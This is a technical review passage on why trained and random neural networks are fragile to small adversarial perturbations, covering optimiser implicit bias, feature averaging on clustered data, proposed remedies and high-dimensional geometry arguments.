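Most large networks are trained with methods other than gradient descent, and these have different biases. Gradient descent takes the steepest downhill step of a given Euclidean length. Measuring length with a different norm gives a different method. For example, the sum of absolute values gives coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to steepest descent in any norm, with that norm replacing $\|\theta\|$ in the minimisation problem.

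Adam, the most common method for language models, divides the recent average of each parameter's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so every parameter moves by about the same amount per step. Steepest descent does the same when the size of a step is measured by the largest change to any parameter. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Adam approaches a KKT point of the problem of minimising the largest absolute parameter. The proof assumes a decaying step size, parameters that converge in direction, and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. In the paper's experiments on 2,048 handwritten digits, the method predicted to maximise the margin in each norm did achieve the largest one, including with ReLU activations.

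In a linear model, the consequences for robustness follow from duality. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) states that the most robust classifier for perturbations measured in one norm is the one whose weights are smallest in the dual norm. The dual of the largest change to any input is the sum of the absolute weights. For the example with one input of 1 and a hundred of 0.2, the three methods give these safe radii:

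| Method | Final weights | Euclidean norm | Largest change to any input | Sum of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | First input only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | Proportional to the example | 2.24 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Adam | All equal | 2.09 | 0.21 | 21 |

Each method is best in one column. Adam does worst when an attacker may change every input a little, the threat considered in most image experiments. Adversarial training reduces the mismatch between the method's norm and the norm that suits the perturbation, but does not always remove it. According to *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024), adversarial training of a linear model minimises a mixture of the two norms, with more weight on the second as the perturbation radius grows. When every input may change a little, gradient descent can therefore have a much larger robust error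 on new data than coordinate descent.

Muon, a newer method, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. Gronich and Vardi proved, under similar assumptions, that Muon favours networks in which every layer's largest singular value is small. This bias is more closely related to robustness, because if no layer of a $k$-layer ReLU network stretches a vector by more than a factor $s$, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $s^k$. Reducing $s$ at a fixed score margin therefore raises a guaranteed safe radius. But their theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and this kind of bound was too loose to be useful for AlexNet. Gronich and Vardi list the effect of these biases on adversarial robustness as an open question.

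The version of Muon used in practice may not have this bias in the long run. It divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, usually $10^{-7}$, and then applies five rounds of a polynomial approximation instead of exact orthogonalisation. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that a linear classifier trained this way on separable data converges to the same direction as under gradient descent. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the divisor is nearly constant, so the update becomes proportional to the gradient. Adam has a similar constant, which Gronich and Vardi leave out because it is usually negligible during real training. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that Adam's bias also depends on the step-size schedule.

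The norm in each theorem therefore depends on details that matter only once the loss is extremely small. The theorems also assume that the model eventually classifies every training example correctly, which language models do not do when predicting the next word of ordinary text.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue for a different kind of theory, which they call learning mechanics. They take physics as their example, where simple laws describe a gas without tracking each molecule. They want a theory that starts from the equations of training, predicts coarse statistics such as the test loss or the sharpness, and is constantly tested against experiment. They cite solvable models, infinite-width limits and empirical laws as evidence that such a theory is emerging. For example, the test loss of large models falls as a power of computing, data and parameters. Researchers can also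 tune step sizes on narrow networks and transfer them to much wider ones.

The programme explicitly prioritises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. This makes sense for predicting test loss, and worst-case bounds have often been too loose to describe real networks. But a correct prediction of test loss does not determine robustness, as the earlier two-dimensional example illustrates. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety among the theory's goals, but none of their ten open directions mentions adversarial perturbations or distribution shift. The closest concern whether training minimises some measure of a function's complexity and how the curvature of the loss affects what a network learns.

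Since robust risk is also an average, a theory of this kind could in principle predict it. One of the regularities that Simon and colleagues describe already involves input gradients. If $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix, then after training

$$W_1^\top W_1\;\approx\;\text{constant}\times\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\nabla_xf(x)\,\nabla_xf(x)^\top\big].$$

The first layer therefore gives the most weight to the input directions to which the output is, on average, most sensitive. This rule is approximate and only partly explained so far. It also describes the output's slope at typical inputs, whereas a robustness guarantee has to bound the slope everywhere within the perturbation radius.

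## Solvable models in which training picks a fragile network

When data fall into many well-separated groups, theorists can work out the network that gradient training reaches and how small a perturbation breaks it. They can also construct a similar network that withstands much larger perturbations, and the gap between the two perturbation sizes grows with the number of groups. The fragility on such data comes from training, since robust networks exist and the training examples contain enough information to find one.

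### Many groups, two labels

The data in this model consist of $K$ groups, such as the ten digits, but each example has one of only two labels, such as "even" or "odd". Group $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, and each input from the group is that centre plus Gaussian noise. The centres have equal lengths and are orthogonal or nearly orthogonal. Several of the papers use centres of length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, but all radii below are for centres of length 1. Two orthogonal centres are then $\sqrt2$ apart, so if they have opposite labels, no classifier can be robust at both beyond a Euclidean radius of $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$.

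Suppose there are 100 groups, 50 in each class. One ReLU unit per class is enough to classify the centres:

$$F_{\text{sum}}(x)=\max\Big(0,\sum_{k\le50}\mu_k\cdot x\Big)-\max\Big(0,\sum_{k>50}\mu_k\cdot x\Big).$$

This network outputs 1 at every positive centre and $-1$ at every negative one. To break it, take the direction

$$u=\frac1{\sqrt K}\Big(\sum_{k\le50}\mu_k-\sum_{k>50}\mu_k\Big),$$

which has length 1 because it adds up $K$ orthogonal vectors of length $1/\sqrt K$. Start at any positive centre and move a distance $\varepsilon$ against $u$. The first sum falls from 1 to $1-50\varepsilon/\sqrt K$ and the second rises from 0 to $50\varepsilon/\sqrt K$. As long as the first sum stays positive, the output is

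$$F_{\text{sum}}(\mu_k-\varepsilon u)=1-\frac{100\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt K}=1-\sqrt K\,\varepsilon.$$

It reaches zero at $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt K=0.1$. At $\varepsilon=0.11$ the two sums are 0.45 and 0.55, and the network's answer is wrong. The calculation doesn't depend on which positive centre we start from, so the same perturbation works for the whole class, and its opposite works for the other class. No shorter perturbation can succeed, because the network's Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt K=10$ and the safe-radius formula gives $1/10$.

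The perturbation changes the input by only 0.01 along each centre. It lowers the component along the input's own centre from 1 to 0.99, which hardly matters by itself, but the network adds up all 100 changes. The changes from random noise mostly cancel. When the input has 10,000 coordinates, noise of length 1 typically changes the output by about 0.1, so the network classifies nearly all noisy inputs correctly, even though the noise is ten times as long as the perturbation that makes it fail.

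The other network detects each centre separately:

$$F_{\text{det}}(x)=\sum_{k\le50}\max(0,\mu_k\cdot x)^3-\sum_{k>50}\max(0,\mu_k\cdot x)^3.$$

Perturb a positive centre by $\delta$. Let $a$ be the amount by which this lowers the component along the input's own centre, and let $b$ be the length of the part of $\delta$ that lies along the negative centres. The input's own detector still outputs at least $(1-a)^3$. The negative detectors output at most $b^3$ in total, because a sum of cubes of nonnegative numbers is at most the cube of the square root of their sum of squares. The other positive detectors can only help. Hence

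$$F_{\text{det}}(\mu_k+\delta)\;\ge\;(1-a)^3-b^3\;>\;0\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad a+b<1.$$

Since $a^2+b^2\le\|\delta\|^2$, the sum $a+b$ is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|$. The answer is therefore safe for $\|\delta\|<1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, which is the best possible radius.

If plain ReLU units replace the cubes, an attacker can slightly activate all 50 negative detectors at once and flip the answer with a perturbation of size about 0.14. A robust detector must respond very little to small inputs, as the cube does. An offset also achieves this. With the units $\max(0,\,2\mu_k\cdot x-1)$, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 changes the answer at any centre.

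The same algebra covers one kind of covariate shift. If a change in the source moves every input by $-0.11u$, the summing network misclassifies every positive centre but still classifies the negative ones correctly, so its accuracy at the centres falls from 100% to 50%. The separate detectors' accuracy would not change. A shift of the same length in a random direction would usually do little harm to either network.

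### Why a small parameter norm favours summing

By the maximum-margin theorem, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimising the parameter norm while keeping every score margin at least 1. We can compare the candidates by this measure. A unit $a\max(0,w\cdot x+b)$ needs a squared parameter norm of at least $2|a|\,\|(w,b)\|$. For the 100 centres this gives:

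| ReLU network | Smallest squared parameter norm | Safe radius at the centres |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 28 | 0.1 |
| One unit per group, no offsets | 200 | 0.14 |
| One unit per group, with offsets | 447 | 0.5 |

More robust networks need larger norms. This only suggests that training picks a fragile network, because training may stop at a stationary point that does not have the smallest norm. The theorems therefore have to show that every stationary point is fragile.

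Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved the first such result. In their setting each group is a single training example, and the $n$ examples have equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal. If both classes make up a fixed share of the data, then at every stationary point a single perturbation of length order $1/\sqrt n$ flips the predicted label of every training example when it is added to the examples in one class and subtracted from those in the other. Yet there is a network with one unit per example that withstands perturbations of a fixed length, about $1/4$ when the examples are orthogonal. The theorem holds for any width and any starting point from which gradient flow fits the data.

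The core of the proof is short. At a stationary point, each unit's incoming weights are a combination of the training inputs that activate it:

$$w_j=a_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates unit $j$ and 0 if it does not. Let $z=\sum_i y_ix_i$. If the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, all the cross terms vanish and

$$w_j\cdot z=a_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,s_{ij}.$$

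This has the same sign as $a_j$. A step against $z$ therefore never raises the weighted sum in a unit with $a_j > 0$, and never lowers it in a unit with $a_j < 0$. The rest of the proof shows that a short step is enough. Vardi and colleagues bound how far below zero the weighted sums in the negative units can be, so these units cannot all be too far below zero to respond. Together, the negative units must also be strong enough to give the negative examples their score of $-1$.

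The theorem covers at most about $d/3$ examples if they are orthogonal, where $d$ is the input dimension, and roughly $\sqrt{d}$ if they are random. Experiments suggest that these limits come from the proof technique. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random examples, with $d$ between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples ended within 10% of the lowest score margin, and a single short perturbation in the predicted direction flipped the classification of all of these. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 hardly changed the length of the perturbation.

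### The same perturbation for new inputs and other networks

Robustness matters more on new examples than on the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the theorem to new inputs from Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. The training set needs at least about $K\ln^2 d$ examples, enough to include every cluster, and can be much larger than $d$. They proved that every stationary point, again at any width, classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but that a perturbation of length on the order of $1/\sqrt K$ flips nearly all of these classifications. The same implicit bias thus leads to both risk close to 0 and robust risk close to 1. A network with one unit per cluster is also accurate, but it withstands perturbations of length $1/8$.

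The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, and it works for every network that gradient flow might reach. This may explain why the distortions that Szegedy and colleagues made for one digit network often fooled another trained on different images of digits.

Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If the clusters are tight, this rule is just as accurate as the network, and changing its answer takes a perturbation comparable in size to the distance between clusters. So this very simple rule is robust when applied to the same data. The ReLU network instead behaves much like the linear classifier $\sum_k y_k\,\mu_k\cdot x$, which is sensitive to all $K$ directions at once.

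These proofs do not identify the function that training finds. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that training from small enough initial weights finds the summing network, up to a scale factor. When they trained a network of 2,000 ReLU units on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, each unit with large weights pointed towards one of the two class averages.

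Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture for a slightly simpler network whose outgoing weights stay fixed. After training, all units with positive outgoing weights have nearly the same incoming weights, a multiple of the sum of the positive centres. The same holds for units with negative outgoing weights and the negative centres. They call this feature averaging. The trained network's accuracy on new inputs is nearly perfect, but its robust accuracy is nearly zero at a radius of order $1/\sqrt K$.

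Their theorem describes ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, whereas the earlier theorems describe the limit of endless training. But it requires exactly orthogonal centres, tiny initial weights, a very small step size and at least on the order of $K^{10}$ inputs. For ten clusters that would be ten billion inputs, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues say these conditions may not be the tightest possible, and they observed the same averaging with ten clusters and 3,072 inputs.

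### A different activation

The first remedy changes the activation so that separate detectors become the easier solution. Min and Vidal proposed the polynomial ReLU, in which a unit outputs

$$a\,\frac{\max(0,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

The ordinary ReLU is the case $p=1$. A larger $p$ shrinks the output when the input and the weights point in different directions.

This could help because separate detectors need a smaller parameter norm than summing does when $p$ is above 2. In the example with 100 groups, separate detectors need a squared norm of 200 for every $p$. Two units that point at the class averages need $4\cdot50^{p/2}$, which is 28 for $p=1$, exactly 200 for $p=2$ and 1,414 for $p=3$.

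Early training has the same threshold. When all the weights are tiny, the outputs are close to zero, so every example has equal influence and the units mostly turn without growing. Let $c_k$ be the cosine of the angle between a positive unit's weights and a positive centre that activates it. Min and Vidal's approximation for training on the exact centres implies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log c_k=p\,c_k^{\,p-2}-(\text{a term that is the same for every such }k).$$

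For a unit with cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 to two positive centres, the first terms are 1.7 and 3.3 when $p=1$, so the cosines become more equal and the unit turns towards the average of the centres. When $p=3$ the terms are 1.8 and 0.9, so the unit turns towards the centre it is already closer to. When $p=2$ the ratio between the cosines does not change.

Min and Vidal's 2024 paper proved only local statements about this turning and left the outcome of training as a conjecture. Their 2025 paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Gaussian mixture models), completed the proof. It showed that for $p>2$ and small enough noise, gradient flow converges without adversarial training to a classifier that withstands perturbations of size close to $\sqrt2/2$. No classifier can do better, because at that radius an attacker can defeat any classifier on at least the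 smaller class's share of the inputs. The proof assumes squared error, equal numbers of examples from every cluster and small initial weights.

### Labels for the groups

The second remedy keeps the ReLU and changes the labels. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict which group each input came from, then summed the group probabilities within each class to get a binary prediction. They proved that, under nearly the same assumptions as before, each unit now aligns with a single centre, and the binary classifier withstands perturbations of a fixed length regardless of the number of groups.

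A network can fit the more detailed labels and still be fragile. In an example from Li and colleagues, the unit for group $j$ has weights equal to $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all the centres in the same class. At $\mu_1$ the first group's score is 2, the other positive groups score 1 and the negative groups score 0. Multiplying the scores by a large constant makes the loss on the group labels almost zero. But with 100 groups, a perturbation of about 0.2 in the direction $-u$ raises the negative groups' scores above the positive ones. Gradient descent finds the robust solution instead, so its implicit bias helps here.

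### Digits and photographs

Both groups tested their remedies on real images. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks of 500 units to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Robust accuracy rose with $p$ at the radii they tested, where the radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and ordinary accuracy was slightly higher than with the plain ReLU. They found the same pattern on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, after merging its 256 classes into ten and using features from a pretrained network as inputs.

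However, the units in the digit experiment did not learn individual digits. Their outputs were more varied than those of ReLU units, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this explains the gain. The polynomial ReLU also improved robustness on the ordinary ten-digit task, where each group already has its own label. So it seems to help for a reason beyond the one in the theorem.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard deep image network, from scratch on digits grouped into even and odd and on CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two. They compared networks trained on the two labels with networks trained on all ten and then tested on the same two-class task. The ten-label networks had higher robust accuracy on both data sets under a standard Euclidean attack.

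To look for averaging directly, they retrained only the last two layers of a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, each unit's weights correlated about equally with the average features of all five classes under its label. With ten labels, each unit's weights correlated mainly with the average features of one class. This matches the theorem well, but the earlier training had already sorted the photographs into clusters. The experiment therefore shows averaging in the last layers when their inputs are already clustered, and leaves open whether the layers that process pixels do anything similar.

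### A robust limit that training does not reach

Theorems about stationary points describe the limit of training as time goes to infinity. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, worked out how fast gradient descent approaches this limit in about the simplest possible case. Their network is $\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2)$, trained on a negative example at $-1$ and a positive one at $1$. The limiting network is as robust as possible, with its decision boundary at 0, a distance of 1 from each example.

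Once each unit responds to only one of the examples, the boundary lies at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only like $\ln t$, so the shortfall in the margin shrinks like $1/\ln t$. A common initialisation sets both offsets to zero, which starts the boundary in the right place, but training then moves it away and brings it back very slowly.

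Smorodinsky and colleagues ran this training 10,000 times, and 2,368 runs reached a small loss. In about a tenth of those, the numerator approached a limit of at least 1. Getting within 0.01 of the best margin would then require a denominator of about 100, which would take more than $10^{40}$ steps to reach.

Slow convergence keeps training from reaching the exact optimum, but it explains little of the severe fragility. With a numerator of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the boundary is off by only about 0.08 after a million steps, so the safe radius is still 0.92. By contrast, in the clustered model with 100 groups, training loses most of the available radius even in the limit of infinite training. Slow convergence is a more serious problem for the theorems of Vardi and Frei, because training may stop far from the stationary point those theorems describe. The finite-time theorem on feature averaging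 partly resolves this problem.

### The implicit bias of adversarial training

Adversarial training has an implicit bias of its own. For a linear classifier, a perturbation that changes each input by at most $c$ lowers the score margin by at most $c\sum_i|w_i|$. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that if some linear classifier withstands radius $c$ on all the training examples, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction

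$$\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\;\min_i\Big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-c\sum_j|w_j|\Big).$$

Earlier proofs needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt d$. This expression still uses the Euclidean norm of $w$, which does not match the attack's norm.

The earlier example has one input of 1 and a hundred inputs of 0.2. The best possible safe radius, measured by the largest change to any input, is 1, and ordinary gradient descent achieves 0.24. The formula subtracts $c$ from each input, replaces negative results with zero, and makes the weights proportional to what remains. Training at $c=0.1$ gives weights proportional to 0.9 for the large input and 0.1 for each small one, which raises the safe radius only to 0.27. The radius is 0.56 at $c=0.19$ and 1 at $c=0.2$, where the small inputs get zero weight.

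Convergence is slow here too, with an error of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ in the worst case. The loss can behave much worse than in ordinary training. For any number of steps $T$ and any $c<2$, Feng and Paudice constructed a data set on which the loss after $T$ steps stays above a positive constant for every step size. The data set is a single example with one input of 2 and very many inputs smaller than $c$. The weights on the small inputs should be zero, but each step overshoots, and the combined penalty keeps the loss high. If training continues forever, the loss increases infinitely often.

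They also measured sharpness while training several kinds of deep network on CIFAR-10. Under adversarial training, sharpness first rose, then gradually fell to well below $2/\eta$, the edge of stability in ordinary training.

This does not settle whether adversarial training would separate the groups in the clustered model. With 100 orthogonal centres, 50 in each class, no linear classifier can be robust to perturbations larger than 0.1, because giving every centre a score margin of 1 requires weights of length at least 10. A linear model cannot learn separate detectors, so answering the question requires a theorem about nonlinear networks.

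### Does this happen in deep networks?

All the theorems on clustered data concern two-layer networks. Min and Vidal also trained a four-layer ReLU network and a network with tanh activations on 20 artificial clusters, and neither became robust. A two-layer network with $p=3$ came close to the best radius. Depth alone therefore does not ensure robustness, although these data satisfy the theorem's assumptions and photographs do not.

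The assumptions about training are probably less restrictive than they look. Vardi and Frei assume very long training but no particular initialisation, while Li and colleagues assume small initial weights but only finite training. Both approaches reach the same radius, so neither assumption is likely to be the cause of the fragility.

The assumption of orthogonal clusters is harder to justify. In the model, training gives a radius smaller than the best possible by a factor of $\sqrt{K/2}$. This factor is about 2.2 for ten clusters, and it would take 20,000 clusters to shrink the radius to 1% of the best possible. Ordinary image classifiers already receive labels for all of their classes, which is the second remedy, yet they are still fragile. If feature averaging is the cause, it must combine many finer features within each class, such as parts of objects or patches of texture. Li and colleagues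 conjecture something like this, and they cite experiments by Sitawarin and others in which labels for the parts of objects made recognition systems more robust.

One could test this mechanism by merging $K$ classes of a large image collection into two, for several values of $K$, and training deep networks from scratch on the merged labels. If averaging is the cause, the robust radius should fall roughly like $1/\sqrt K$ relative to the distance between classes, and training on the original labels should restore it. As a control, one could split each merged class into random subsets and train on those labels instead. There would be as many random labels as original ones, but they wouldn't correspond to real features, so if they improved robustness equally, averaging would not be the explanation.

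Perturbations provide another way to test whether a network averages or uses separate detectors. The most efficient attack on a network that averages moves the hidden features slightly towards many groups of the wrong class at once, while the most efficient attack on separate detectors moves them a long way towards one group. Researchers could measure which happens in an ordinary classifier, but they would first have to identify the finer groups within each class.

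## Random networks and high-dimensional geometry

Networks are usually fragile before training begins. Theorists have proved for many common designs that when the weights are random, as they usually are at the start of gradient descent, some perturbation much smaller than the input almost always changes the network's answer. Other theorems show that fragility can come from the data. If the inputs are spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, any classifier with a modest error rate misclassifies some point close to nearly every input. Neither argument involves the implicit bias of training, so both are alternatives to feature averaging as explanations of fragility.

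### Many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they are too linear, whereas early guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In a linear classifier, changing each of the $d$ inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the average absolute weight stays the same, this reduction grows in proportion to $d$, so tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score.

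ReLU networks and LSTMs are designed to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. If they are linear enough, an attacker should need only one gradient to fool them. The fast gradient sign method tests this by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for the digits 3 and 7 from 1.6% to 99%. It also made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

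How short can a successful perturbation be? If a linear classifier has no offset, the distance from $x$ to its boundary is $\|x\|$ times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$, ignoring its sign. The squared cosines between $x$ and any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random $w$ the average squared cosine is $1/d$. The boundary therefore typically lies at a distance of about

$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

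A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. A random linear classifier therefore typically changes its answer when the image, treated as a vector, is moved in the right direction by about 1/388 of its length, or 0.26%. If the pixel values are around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the attacker moves each one up or down by the same amount, that amount needs to be only about 0.0016. This is less than half the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

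Random noise is also nearly at right angles to $w$, so to change the classification it has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the best perturbation, or roughly as long as the image itself. Fawzi and Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this gap between robustness to noise and robustness to chosen perturbations for linear and quadratic classifiers.

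### Why random networks behave like linear functions

The same distance appears in networks with random weights. Consider an input of length $\sqrt d$ and the two-layer network

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where each $a_j$ is randomly 1 or $-1$ and each $w_j$ is a Gaussian vector of length about 1. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, compare three quantities. The output is about 1 in size, because the $m$ terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The input gradient also has a length of about 1, for the same reason. For a smooth activation, the second derivatives are only of order $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms, so the gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to its own length. Near $x$, then, the network is almost a linear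 function with a value of about 1 and a slope of about 1. A step of constant length reaches zero, and that step is shorter than the input by a factor of order $\sqrt d$.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use the same three steps for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image. They show that, with high probability, some constants $a$ and $C$ satisfy

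$$|f(x)|\le a,\qquad \|\nabla f(x)\|\ge C,\qquad \|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|\le \tfrac C3\ \text{ for }\ \|\delta\|\le\tfrac{2a}{C}.$$

The gradient's length is therefore at least $2C/3$ everywhere within $2a/C$ of the input. If the output is positive, following the gradient downhill for that distance lowers it by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a,$$

which makes it negative. The full proof shows that a single gradient step is also enough.

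The third step is usually the hardest, and earlier proofs of it needed various restrictions. The first, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), requires every layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues dropped this condition for two-layer networks, as long as the width is not exponential in $d$. They note that for ReLU networks, an attacker can use the same direction, $\sum_j a_jw_j$, for most inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another.

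These limits on width left open the possibility that extremely wide networks are more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022) ruled this out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, which proves the result for almost any activation and any width that grows with $d$. The proof is difficult because the attack direction depends on the same random weights as the network. But each unit's response at $x$ depends only on $w_j\cdot x$, the part of its weights along $x$. The part at right angles to $x$ is independent of that response, so a proof can treat it as freshly drawn. The gradient is then almost entirely a random vector at right angles to $x$, and it is enough to show that the network is nearly linear along that direction.

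### Very deep random networks

Depth can remove the fragility, though not in a useful way. When a wide random ReLU layer receives two inputs separated by an angle $\theta$, its outputs are separated by an angle $\theta'$ given approximately by

$$\cos\theta'=\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi}+\Big(1-\frac\theta\pi\Big)\cos\theta.$$

Two inputs at right angles are 71 degrees apart after one layer and 60 degrees apart after two, and the angle keeps shrinking towards zero with depth. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the network has at least $d^3$ layers and its widths lie in a suitable range, then with probability at least 0.9 it is nearly constant over all inputs of a given length. Its answer therefore doesn't change under a small perturbation, or even when the input is replaced with a completely different one of the same length. They do not know how fragility changes at intermediate depths.

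### From random weights to trained ones

A random linear classifier is fragile because its weights are independent of the input, and training makes them depend on the data. If two classes have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$, a trained classifier with $w=\mu$ has its boundary at distance $\|\mu\|$ from each centre in any dimension. The random-network theorems therefore do not apply to trained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

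Some evidence suggests that ordinary training leaves part of the original weakness in place. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate even digits from odd ones, using images scaled to a length of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt d=1$. For most of the 1,000 examples they attacked, gradient descent found a successful perturbation a few units long. That is close to the predicted scale, but for some examples it is more than a tenth of the image's length. The experiment also used only one resolution, so it cannot show how the distance depends on $d$.

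Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, varied the resolution of digit images by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the height and width doubles the Euclidean length of every image and every difference between images, so the largest perturbation a classifier could withstand doubles too. For a random linear classifier, the typical perturbation needed to change the output is proportional to $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, which stays the same because $\|x\|$ and $\sqrt d$ both double. Ordinarily trained networks became far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, the radius at which networks failed roughly doubled each time the height and width did, so the loss of robustness at higher resolution came from ordinary training, not from the data.

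A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The finding does refute the strict version, in which both images lie in one region. But the random-network theorems require only that the gradient change little in total, and in a wide network a path can cross thousands of regions while the gradient barely changes. A better test would measure how much the gradient changes along the path.

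### Isoperimetry

The second kind of argument makes no assumption about the network. It relies on isoperimetry, the property of some high-dimensional distributions that every function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs. Let $A$ be a region containing half of the inputs. The distance from $x$ to $A$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it is nearly constant on most inputs. Since it equals zero on $A$, almost every input must lie close to $A$.

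The standard example is the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. If $A$ covers at least half of the sphere, the share of the sphere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $A$, measured along the surface, is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac\pi8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For $n=150{,}528$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 99.97%. On a sphere in three dimensions, a hemisphere extended by the same distance covers only 50.5%. In high dimensions, almost all of the surface lies very near the equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole.

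Isoperimetry can also show that random networks have adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses the fact that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. Random weights have no preferred direction, so a random network behaves at $x$ as a fixed network does at a random rotation of $x$. If the activations satisfy $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, negating the input negates the output, so the output is positive for half of the rotations and negative for the other half. By isoperimetry, nearly every rotation is therefore close to one where the output has the opposite sign. Only the first layer has to be random, and there can be any number of later layers, of any width. A separate theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

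This proof does not show how to find the perturbation. Its bound on the distance also depends on the number of channels (the values stored at each position). A colour photograph has only three, too few for a useful guarantee. Daniely and Mehalel replaced the number of channels with the total number of inputs, which gives essentially the shortest possible distance. But their theorem does not cover the ReLU, and it limits how much the number of channels can grow between layers, whereas image networks often go from three channels to dozens in the first layer.

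### Small error regions on a sphere

Classifiers usually get far fewer than half of their inputs wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, worked out what happens with smaller error regions. Their data lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. Suppose a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement of errors that keeps them farthest from other points on average is a single round cap, and this gives the approximate limit

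$$\text{average distance to the nearest error}\;\le\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. For $\mu=0.01$ it is 2.33. The limits are as follows:

| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 | 0.018 |

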